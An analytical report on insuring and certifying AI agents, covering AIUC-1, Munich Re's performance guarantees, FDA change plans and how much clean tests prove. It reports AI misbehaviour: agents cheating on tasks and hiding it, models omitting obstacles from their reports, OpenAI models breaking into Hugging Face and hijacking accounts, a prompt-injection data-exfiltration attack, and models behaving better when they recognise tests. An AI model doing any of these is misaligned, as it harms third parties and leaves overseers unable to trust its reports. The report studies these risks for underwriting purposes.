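AIUC has an interest in preventing ordinary losses. But once a loss has wiped out the year's profit, further losses cost AIUC nothing directly, unless the insurers can carry the deficit into later years or reclaim past payments. AIUC therefore has the least at stake in the rare, very large failures that insurers fear most. Mindgard describes AIUC as keeping a commission on premiums, possibly with a further payment when claims are low. If part of the commission is fixed, AIUC has even less at stake than in the example.

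AIUC also earns certification fees. In the earlier example of adverse selection, a careless firm had expected losses $80,000 a year higher than a careful one. At a 30% profit share, passing the careless firm would cost AIUC about $24,000 a year in expected profit. If certifying it brought in $60,000 and the work cost $30,000, AIUC would still gain $6,000, before counting any premium. These figures are also invented, and a higher fee or a smaller profit share would make leniency more tempting. The temptation is also stronger when a certified company buys no insurance, because AIUC then collects the fee and bears none of the losses. Such companies may be common, since Dattani expects almost every valuable use of AI to need outside testing, but not all of them to need insurance.

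Kvist's other argument is probably stronger. He said that if losses are large, insurers will stop working with AIUC and it will go out of business. A few professional insurers that see every claim are better placed to punish a lenient certifier than the many investors who relied on credit ratings. But insurers need enough claims to recognise leniency, and a young programme may have very few. Liability claims can also take years to settle, and by then AIUC may have certified hundreds more agents.

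Combining these jobs in one company isn't necessarily a mistake. Hartford Steam Boiler influenced the rules for building boilers, inspected them and insured them, and it had good reason to inspect carefully because it paid claims from its own funds. AIUC would resemble Hartford more closely if it had to cover, say, the first 20% of every loss itself. Dattani prefers to leave the losses to large insurers, which can spread them across many other kinds of business and raise capital more cheaply. He is right that this costs less, but it also weakens the founders' answer to the rating-agency objection.

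Outsiders do have some influence over what the standard contains. Sensiba says that more than 250 security leaders from large companies back it, and that the research organisation MITRE and a Stanford laboratory helped develop it. Many of these leaders work for companies that buy agents, so they have reason to want strict requirements, but they don't decide whether a particular agent passes.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and says that certificates should inform an institution's judgement without replacing it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This warning applies to AIUC's own insurance partners, because if AIUC's tests miss an attack, every agent those partners insure may be exposed to it, however different the agents' businesses are.

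### The agent in the certificate and the agent in use

An AIUC-1 certificate applies to a particular system. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for instance, describes the certificate of Alpharun, which sells AI sales coaching, as covering a specific AI system or product. But Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools, data and settings the auditor should consider.

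Suppose a software company has two agents, one that answers questions about opening hours and one that can pay refunds. The company could certify only the first and put the certificate on its home page, where a customer would naturally assume it covered both. Schellman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. That is good practice, but a vendor in a hurry to win a contract has a reason to start with whichever agent is easiest to certify.

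The boundary is even harder to follow on a platform. ElevenLabs says customers have deployed more than three million voice agents on its platform. Each customer supplies its own instructions and data, so an agent could read out an old refund policy even if ElevenLabs' software worked perfectly. ElevenLabs does not claim that its certificate covers all these agents. It says agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification and that customers can complete the rest in weeks. One customer finished in four weeks for an agent that handles property inquiries.

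AIUC makes the same distinction in its advice to financial regulators, arguing that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up the supplier's product properly. It wants assessments to go beyond the underlying model and cover everything that determines what the agent can do, including the model version, prompts, data sources, tools, permissions, spending limits and points at which a person must approve an action.

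An insurer could attach such a list to the policy. If the certificate covers an agent with read-only access to customer records, the policy could cover that agent and require notice before anyone lets the agent edit the records. Without a list, the insurer and the customer may disagree after a loss about whether the agent that caused it was the one AIUC tested. A supplier's update to the model can create the same dispute even if the customer has changed nothing.

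The policy should also state what happens if an agent fails a quarterly test. Mindgard found no published procedure for repairs or a grace period. Cancelling cover at once would protect the insurer but could leave a company uninsured just as it learns that its agent is dangerous. It would also give AIUC a strong reason not to fail any agent. Giving the company a month to repair the fault, with a lower coverage limit in the meantime, would be a reasonable compromise.

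### Cover without a certificate

Other insurers rely on different evidence when they sell AI cover. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, has offered AI liability insurance through Lloyd's of London insurers since 2025. It assesses the customer's model and can pay if the model later performs worse than it did in the assessment. Testudo, another start-up, studies lawsuits over generative AI to judge which companies are likely to face claims. AXA XL and Coalition have added cover for certain AI losses to their cyber insurance.

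Insurers can therefore sell this cover without a certificate, though they still need information. Armilla's assessment provides much of what AIUC's tests do, and Armilla can ask about exactly the failures its policy covers. Lawsuits show what courts and claimants treat as harm, which a simulated attack can't. But most of the lawsuits so far concern how developers trained their models, so they are little help in predicting whether a new refund agent will make mistakes. Adding AI to a cyber policy is cheap and convenient, but the insurer may rely on the same kind of questionnaire that failed Travelers.

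A certificate has the clearest advantage for small policies, because several insurers can rely on one test that none could afford to run for a single customer. The vendor may also pay for the test mainly to win contracts, and some vendors want insurance for the same reason. Labenz said he asked the founder of Tasklet, which makes AI agents, whether he would like insurance, and the founder said yes, if only to reassure business customers.

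This advantage conflicts with the founders' argument about incentives. AIUC's pay depends on losses under the policies it arranges. If a rival insurer accepted AIUC-1 and sold its own policy, AIUC would lose nothing when that insurer paid a claim. The more widely insurers use the certificate, the less of the resulting risk AIUC shares. Other insurers would then need a different safeguard, such as random retests by a laboratory they choose and pay.

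All these products also compete with silent cover in older policies. AIUC estimates that such cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure, which implies that the specialist market is still small.

The percentage can only be rough. Calculating it would require knowing how much harm agents could cause, which policies the affected companies hold, and how courts would read policies that don't mention AI. Dattani says insurers aren't set up to collect the relevant loss data. He cites a study by the accounting firm EY in which large companies reported AI losses of around $1 million, while smaller firms reported losing thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. He thinks many companies absorb such losses, so their insurers never hear about them. That suggests insurers haven't priced the risk, but it doesn't show that the silent share is 90% rather than, say, 70%.

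Silent cover also reduces what a company will pay for a specialist policy. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a $2 million loss, for an expected cost of $10,000. If the company's existing policy has a 50% chance of covering that loss, it already provides $5,000 of expected value at no extra charge. A $15,000 specialist policy would add only $5,000, and the company might buy it only because a large customer insists. As insurers add AI exclusions to older policies, the specialist policy becomes worth more.

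*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. That would be at least 20 times the $50 million that AIUC advertises. Standards are only one of the proposal's eight components. Insurers would also need shared incident data, models of catastrophic losses, clearer contracts, and better ways to choose customers, set prices, monitor agents and handle claims. Kvist similarly wants insurers to start with losses in the millions, which happen often enough to provide data, and cover larger ones as they gain confidence. Insurers could learn from frequent small losses whether certified agents produce fewer claims, but they would learn much less about a fault that makes thousands of agents fail on the same day.

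## Performance guarantees and medical-device plans: covering systems that change

AIUC retests each certified agent every quarter, but the company that runs the agent can change it between tests. Many changes are too small to matter to an insurer, but others leave the insurer covering a system that nobody has tested. Munich Re has dealt with this problem since 2018 by insuring the measured performance of AI models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead lets medical-device makers agree on some software updates with it in advance.

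### How an AI product changes

Suppose a retailer has a certified agent that answers customers' questions and pays refunds. The retailer might replace the underlying model with a newer or cheaper one, rewrite the agent's instructions, or give it a new tool, such as access to the warehouse's stock records. The retailer or its supplier might also retrain the model on new data.

The agent's performance can also drift even if nobody changes the agent. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the right answer to the same input changes.

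Covariate shift is the easier kind for an insurer to handle. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 10% of questions about bulky goods. If 5% of questions concern bulky goods, its overall failure rate is 1.45% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%). If the retailer starts selling furniture and that share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 3.7%, even though the failure rate for each kind of question hasn't changed. An insurer that has separate test results for each kind of question can recalculate the overall rate without new tests.

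Concept drift can make the tests themselves wrong. If a new law gives customers 30 days to return goods instead of 14, an agent that still says 14 is wrong, and so is the answer key for the old tests. Someone has to notice the new law and update the tests before a retest can reveal the agent's error.

Replacing the model can change the risk much more. On 1 December 2026 the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for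 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating rates can differ widely even between models from the same supplier. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. These rates describe Gray Swan's scenarios, and a refund agent may have far fewer opportunities to cheat. Small gaps may also be due to chance. Even with 1,000 runs per model, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which cheated in 1.1% of runs, would be well within normal random variation. But chance can't explain a gap of 62 points, so an insurer that has priced an agent running on one model should not assume the price fits another.

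A newer model isn't always safer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also saw weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and adjusted what the models would refuse. Scores on most other alignment tests were similar. The drop in improper actions might outweigh the other changes for an agent that edits files, but the missing obstacles could matter more for one whose reports go straight to a client.

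Instructions can have large effects too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models the same cybersecurity tasks with different instructions. Strict warnings against cheating reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A company that adds a safety warning to its agent's instructions may therefore make the agent less safe, and would have to test the agent to find out.

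Developers also release models quickly. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on that model's safety tests, on 3 September. It followed with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. All four reports came out within 75 days, so they could fall between two of AIUC's quarterly tests. Few customers would use all of these models. But the 7 October report covered an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which kept their names, so a policy that identified either model only by name would not show the change.

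### aiSure: insuring a measured result

Munich Re's aiSure policies pay according to how well an AI system performs in use. An AI provider and its customer agree on a metric, such as the share of fraudulent payments a model catches, and a threshold the model must reach. They measure its performance on real work. If it falls short, the provider owes the customer compensation and the insurer covers the cost. A company can also buy this insurance for AI it uses itself. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies drift as the main peril aiSure has covered since 2018.

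According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff examine how a provider builds, updates and monitors its model, and look for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use records of past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. Emerj, an AI research and media company, reports that Munich Re bases the threshold on the probability distribution of the chosen metric, which describes how much the score varies.

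Suppose a model's monthly accuracy has averaged 96.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the model will miss a guarantee of 95.5% in about 2.3% of months, which gives a 24% chance of at least one payout in a year. Lowering the guarantee to 95% cuts that chance to about 1.6%. But if drift then reduces the average accuracy to 96%, a decline customers might never notice, a payout becomes about 15 times as likely, and the chance returns to 24%. Munich Re therefore has good reason to check how the provider monitors the model as well as how accurate it was last year.

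One of the insured products keeps changing. TWAICE's software estimates the health of electric-car batteries without manual testing (Carrier Management, 2022). It builds a simulated copy of each battery and continuously updates the copy to match the real one. A certificate issued on one day would be little evidence that the software's estimates were accurate a year later. Munich Re can still back a guarantee that the estimates are accurate, because someone can test a battery by hand and compare the result with the estimate.

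The method is harder to use when it takes a long time to find out whether the model was right. Munich Re also gives the example of a bank that wants an AI model to replace the valuers who price houses before it grants a mortgage. The bank may learn that the model overvalued a house only when a borrower defaults years later and the house goes on sale. Frauds that a detection model misses may never be discovered, in which case the model's score will look better than it should.

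The metric also determines which harms the insurer pays for. Suppose a provider guarantees that its model will catch 95% of fraudulent payments, and the model catches 96% of the 2,000 that a bank receives in a quarter. The bank gets no compensation, even if one of the 80 missed payments was for $2 million, or if most of the victims were elderly customers. The contract could count dollars instead of payments, or set a threshold for each group of customers, but someone would have to anticipate the problem when writing it. Munich Re also describes a much stricter guarantee, under which the insurer pays for every fraud the model misses.

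The guarantee does not cover claims of discrimination or copyright infringement, which Munich Re insures under separate aiSure policies. In February 2026 the specialist insurer Mosaic began selling performance cover based on aiSure, with limits of up to €15 million (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each model and guarantee. Customers still need cyber and technology policies for outages, data breaches and negligent deployment, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

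Munich Re considers this kind of insurance suited to frequent, small losses. That seems right, because an agent's most damaging act may barely affect its score. For example, a refund agent that handles 99% of requests correctly could meet its target in the same month that it emails the customer database to a stranger.

The insurer also still has to track changes to the system it guarantees. If the provider replaces the model, Munich Re will have set its price using past scores from a different system. The customer still has its guarantee, but the insurer may now be charging far too little for it.

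### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change may have to apply again. Repeated applications are slow for software that a manufacturer wants to retrain every few months. In 2019 the agency proposed that manufacturers describe planned changes in their original application. If the FDA authorises such a plan, called a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can later make the listed changes without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's current advice, which is not binding.

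A plan has three parts. One is the description of modifications, which lists exactly what a company intends to change. For example, a company selling software that looks for cancer in photographs of skin lesions might list retraining the model on photographs from a second brand of camera.

In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will make and check each change. The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance divides this into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For example, the company might promise to keep 2,000 new photographs out of the training data, test the retrained software on them, and release it only if it finds at least 94% of cancers overall and for every skin tone.

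The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of the planned changes and how the company will reduce the risks. Retraining for the new camera, for example, would let more clinics use the software but might make it worse at reading photographs from the old camera.

Slides from the FDA state that an authorised plan becomes a technological characteristic of the device, which makes it part of what the agency has approved. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as it described them. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a change needs a new application if it is not in the plan, or if it cannot meet the plan's methods or acceptance criteria. If the retrained software found 96% of cancers overall but only 91% on dark skin, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The company also couldn't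 use the plan to start diagnosing rashes, even if the software diagnosed them well.

An insurer could write something similar into a policy, agreeing with the customer beforehand which updates it will cover, which tests each must pass, and which need a new price. The customer would then know whether a change affects its cover before making it.

The tests need rules for repeated attempts, because a manufacturer can pass by trying often enough. Suppose a retrained version is slightly too weak and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). The protocol should therefore require any version that passes to pass again on previously unused photographs. An insurer should also ask how many versions failed first.

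These plans work best for narrow products such as skin-lesion software, which does one task whose results a biopsy can check. A retailer's agent does many tasks, and its next foundation model will come from a supplier that may not reveal how it trained the model. The retailer could list "a new version of the supplier's model" as a planned change, but it would need tests for everything the agent can do. The plans are also a poor fit for drift, because they cover changes that the manufacturer makes, and drift happens without the manufacturer changing anything. The manufacturer has to monitor the software's results to know when to retrain it.

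### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

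A provider that wants its screening software to keep learning from new applications can therefore describe that learning at the start, much as a device manufacturer can for the FDA. An unplanned move to another foundation model would require a new assessment if it affected compliance. A company that buys screening software and substantially modifies it also takes on the provider's legal duties, so an insurer should ask customers how they have modified the AI systems they bought.

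The FDA's staff read a manufacturer's plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They may also be the first to judge whether a change they made was substantial. An insurer can ask for the documents, which should be useful but will not contain an outsider's opinion.

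Insurers will also have to wait for them. The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

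### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Someone has to test every update, no matter who approves it. Suppose an agent passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. When an agent passes a large number of tests without a failure, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20).

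| Independent tests with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million tasks at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

At $500 per failure, 1,000 failures would cost $500,000. The true rate may be much lower than the limit. An insurer that considered every failure rate equally likely before the tests would now expect about one failure in 3,000 tasks, or 333 in a million, at a cost of about $167,000. It might still base its price on a rate closer to the limit, because it has little reason to trust its starting assumption. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

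The result applies only to the version the tester examined. After a material update, the tester needs another 3,000 clean results to restore the same limit. Checking only whether the update has made anything worse does not take much less testing. The tester would need about 2,300 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

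An insurer could give the old tests partial credit. If it treated each as a tenth of a new one, 3,000 clean results would count as 300 after the update, and the limit would rise to 1%. But the tenth is a guess, probably too cautious if the company has only corrected a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions and too generous if it has replaced the model.

As with ElevenLabs' tests, many of the 3,000 may be variations on one another. Suppose they consist of 100 scenarios with 30 wordings each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics then divides the number of tests by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.5, or 15.5. That leaves the equivalent of about 194 independent tests and raises the limit to about 1.5%, 15 times what it would be if all 3,000 were independent. If no test fails, the insurer can't estimate the correlation from the results and must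 assume one.

Graders also make mistakes. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used a language model to look for cheating in its tests. It warned that this monitor may miss some cases, so the true rates could be higher than those measured. If a grader catches only half of an agent's failures, 3,000 tests with no detected failures put the upper limit on the agent's failure rate at 0.2%.

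Finally, the limit holds only for tasks like those in the tests. If 1% of the agent's real tasks are of a kind the tester never thought of, and the agent fails on 20% of them, that adds 2,000 failures in a million tasks, twice as many as the limit seemed to allow. OpenAI similarly warns that, for GPT-6 Astra, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A model may also behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use.

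### Certify the process, keep testing, or insure the developer

An insurer could accept a certificate for how a company tests and approves changes. The certificate would remain valid through hundreds of updates and cost little per update. Like a SOC 2 report, though, it would not show that any particular update was sound. It is best suited to frequent, minor changes, such as new wording in an agent's instructions, where a single mistake is unlikely to cost much.

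Continuous retesting produces direct evidence about the current version, but it gets expensive. If each test cost $1, running 3,000 tests on every weekly update would cost $156,000 a year. A large supplier could spread that over thousands of customers, but a small retailer could not. The supplier's tests also would not cover the instructions and tools that the retailer has added.

Reviewing a sample of real work is cheaper and reveals drift. If a retailer checks 500 conversations a month and the agent fails in 1% of them, it should find about five failures. But if a serious failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, a month's sample has only about a 5% chance of including one, so the retailer would probably learn about it from a customer complaint.

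Weil would insure the developer instead of any particular model. Commercial liability policies usually run for a year and cover everything the customer does, and the premium changes as the business changes. Weil compares this with workers' compensation, where the insurer sets the premium from the employer's estimated payroll and corrects it at the end of the year. Under his proposal, the existing policy would cover ordinary model updates. The insurer would reassess the developer after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those it originally evaluated.

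This avoids gaps in cover and arguments over which version caused a loss, but it can be hard to decide which updates are ordinary. The name GPT-6.2 Astra suggests a minor revision of GPT-6, but Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that it is the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That is presumably the sort of new capability Weil has in mind. The insurer would know about it only because OpenAI tested for it and published the result. A policy on Weil's model should therefore require the developer to share its test results before each release, whatever the version number.

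Weil's proposal concerns the developers of the most advanced models, but insurers of ordinary businesses could copy parts of it. The Edinburgh Futures Institute suggests basing premiums on usage, which would work much like the payroll correction. An agent that handles two million tasks a year has twice as many chances to fail as one that handles one million, even if its failure rate stays the same.

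For the retailer's refund agent, combining these methods would probably work better than using any one alone. The insurer could sell a yearly policy that allows wording changes under a certified process and requires a monthly sample of real conversations. A new model, or a new tool that can move money, would require notice and new tests. Until the tests were finished, the insurer could continue the cover but require a low cap on refunds. The cap would work whichever model is running, as long as the agent can't change the cap.

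The insurer could still face many claims at once if a faulty update reached many of its customers at the same time. Suppose 1,000 policyholders adopt a new model on the same day, and a fault costs each of them $20,000. The insurer owes $20 million. If only 100 of them switch in the first week, and the fault is discovered before the rest follow, it owes $2 million. Underwriters Laboratories got this kind of early warning from the first few fires that a bad socket caused. An AI insurer would have to use its policies to get early warning, by asking customers to adopt new models at different times. That would be possible only if the supplier kept the old model available long enough for the later customers to wait.

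## The Hugging Face breach of 2026: failures and losses that certification may miss

AIUC's tests, Munich Re's guarantees and the FDA's change plans all concern systems that somebody sells or uses. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI had not yet released broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face was neither the developer nor a customer, and a certifier checking one of OpenAI's products would have had no reason to look for this risk.

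### The breach and its cost

Hugging Face reported a security incident in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models had caused it during an evaluation of their hacking skills (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). OpenAI described the hack as inadvertent and "unprecedented" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake*, 2026). The same models had also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). News emerged in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026).

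It is unclear who ultimately paid. Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion first, whoever was responsible. A company in its position can claim on its own cyber policy, if it has one, or ask the developer for compensation. The developer's liability insurer would then ask whether its policy covers harm done during research, and whether anyone intended the harm. Liability policies usually exclude intended harm, but that rule is awkward to apply when a model tried to break in and no person wanted it to attack that company. The Justice Department has long prosecuted people who hack into companies, but *Autonomous AI hacks Raise Thorny Questions of Legal Accountability* (Tucker, 2026) describes how unsettled criminal liability is when an AI system does the hacking.

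The insurance press covered the breach quickly. By the end of July Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had also broken into outside systems, and Sellers (2026), in *OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago*, asked how worried insurers should be. Ortutay (2026), in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, described a run of alarming announcements by AI companies since the breach. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reported that the insurer Allianz Commercial, which has set up a centre for AI risks and claims, warned in November that confirmed AI losses were "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". These are signs of concern, but it is hard to identify a price or policy term that an insurer changed because of the breach, and insurers had begun to exclude AI losses months before it.

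### What a certificate from June would have covered

Suppose OpenAI had obtained an AIUC-1 certificate in June 2026 for an agent that answers customers' questions. The breach would not have made the certificate less accurate, because it described that agent, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were different ones that no customer could buy. AIUC-1 does require companies to guard against use in cyberattacks, but a company can meet that requirement with documents.

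A SOC 2 report on OpenAI might have been more relevant, since it would have covered internal controls. But OpenAI could have excluded its test environment for unreleased models from the report, as METR did with its developers' sandboxes. An ISO 42001 certificate would have shown that OpenAI had procedures for assessing risks, but not that they worked on a particular day in July.

Hugging Face could also have held a clean SOC 2 report at the time of the breach, because an attacker who finds a flaw nobody knew about can break into a company that follows all of its own security rules.

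An insurer that relied on any of these documents would have had accurate information, but not about the risk that led to this breach. This counts in favour of Weil's proposal to insure the developer, because such a policy would normally cover its research. However, a wider policy is harder to underwrite, because the insurer would need to know how often the developer tests dangerous skills and how closely anyone monitors the tests. No product certificate contains this information.

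By June, OpenAI's agents had already been probing Hugging Face for weeks. An examiner with access to those agents' records might have found the problem before the main breach, but testing a customer-service product would not have revealed it.

### How certifiers and insurers use lists of AI failures

Certifiers use public lists of AI failures to help decide what to test. OWASP, a non-profit network of software security specialists, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models and, since December 2025, another list of ten for AI agents. Contributors propose, debate and rank the risks, so the lists reflect expert opinion rather than measured frequencies. MITRE, the research organisation that helped with AIUC-1, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems, based on real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. The November 2025 version has 16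 tactics, which are an attacker's aims, and 84 techniques for achieving them.

A tester can turn an entry such as prompt injection into an experiment, for example by sending an agent an email with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list and checking whether the agent obeys. An underwriter can use the same entry to ask an applicant for the results of such a test. Leung and colleagues report that insurers already use these lists as underwriting evidence, including for AIUC-1, Armilla's warranties and HSB's cover for small businesses. The shared names also help insurers compare reports from different testers.

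OWASP's list of risks for AI agents already included "rogue agents" seven months before the Hugging Face breach. An insurer that read the list in December would have known about the danger but not what to charge for covering it, because an entry gives very little information about how often a failure will happen or whom it will hurt.

The lists also change faster than insurance contracts. In March 2026 OWASP published a draft list of risks from agent "skills", the add-on packages that teach an agent new tasks. By May, none of the insurance products that Leung and colleagues examined had been reworded to address these risks.

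### 55 threats and 26 insurance products

In a study dated May 2026, Leung and colleagues tried to establish which of these failures insurers cover. They listed 55 threats, mostly from the OWASP and MITRE lists, and 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of all | Share of those with a position |
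|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position, or not applicable | 969 | 67.8% | – |

The 52.7% depends heavily on which items went into the table. Of the 26 items, 14 are products that insurers sell specifically to cover AI, six are ordinary policies such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. The percentage also can't be a share of the market, because a start-up's new policy counts as much as a type of policy that thousands of companies hold.

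The evidence also comes mostly from marketing material. If an insurer's website named hallucinations, the coders counted them as covered, even though the contract might exclude much of that cover. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count of covered combinations an upper bound. The coders counted 44 of the 55 threats as covered by AIUC's policy and only 12 by Munich Re's aiSure. A customer may still find aiSure's narrow promise, which is tied to a measured result, easier to enforce than a broad one, so the higher count doesn't make AIUC's policy better.

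The gaps in coverage are more reliable findings than the totals, because insurers rarely leave a selling point out of their marketing. No product expressly covered losses from employees who use AI tools without permission. None offered cover for the combined losses across many insurers' customers if a widely used foundation model failed.

Another gap concerns what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": an agent that can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. A stranger can hide instructions in the text and have the agent send back the private data. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks, which is too few when an attacker can keep trying. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this attack. No product in the study expressly covered or excluded this combination, and Leung and colleagues recommend fixing it before trying to insure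 it. Certifiers seem very well suited to checking for it, because an engineer can look up an agent's permissions without guessing what an attacker will write.

Leung and colleagues also describe a companion paper, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, which matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products expressly covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Public incidents may undercount drift, because a fraud detector that gets slightly worse every month doesn't make the news as a fake video of a chief executive does. These counts alone therefore don't show that insurers are covering the wrong things.

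### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits leave out

The same difficulty affects the 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that RAND studied. Most of the incidents involve misinformation and deepfakes, and most of the lawsuits are disputes over intellectual property and training. Only 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits cover everything else that can go wrong with generative AI. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, points out that companies that merely use AI, who are most of a broker's clients, barely appear in the data.

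These companies may still have many unreported losses. A retailer whose AI agent pays a wrong refund has no reason to tell anyone. Even when a company files a claim, its insurer may not record that AI was involved. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. According to Hinton, Allianz's explanation is that most insurers cannot yet track AI claims and file them under cyber, product liability or directors' liability. Sometimes nobody knows that AI was involved, because an employee used a public tool without approval. An insurer would probably have recorded a claim by Hugging Face as an ordinary cyber claim.

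Court records have different gaps. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared an incident database with US federal court opinions. About 26% of the incidents fell under AI system safety, failures and limitations, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of incidents, but the closest category in the court data made up under 5% of opinions. Many disputes also settle before a judge writes an opinion.

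Even a complete count of failures would not give an insurer a failure rate, because the insurer would also need to know how many businesses use agents. Suppose public records contain 100 serious failures of business agents in a year. If 100,000 businesses use agents, that is one failure per 1,000 businesses. If two million do, it is one per 20,000. But if only one failure in 20 becomes public, the second rate is also one per 1,000. An insurer that knows neither the number of users nor the share of failures that become public could overestimate or underestimate the rate by a factor of 20.

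The records are more useful as a list of causes. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND identified six: model error, security flaws, violations of information rights and copyright, violations of personal and civil rights, malicious use, and misconduct by management. To get better counts, CSIS wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to run an incident database modelled on aviation's voluntary reporting system. CSIS considers this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. Insurers would still have to collect figures on how much their customers use AI before they could calculate rates from the reports.

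### When a model recognises a test

Tests can supply some of what the records lack, provided the model behaves in a test as it would at work. But a model may recognise a test because the company in it has an obviously invented name, or because the chance to cheat is suspiciously convenient. It may then behave better than usual, perhaps because its developer rewarded good behaviour in similar scenarios during training, and the tester would see only the good result.

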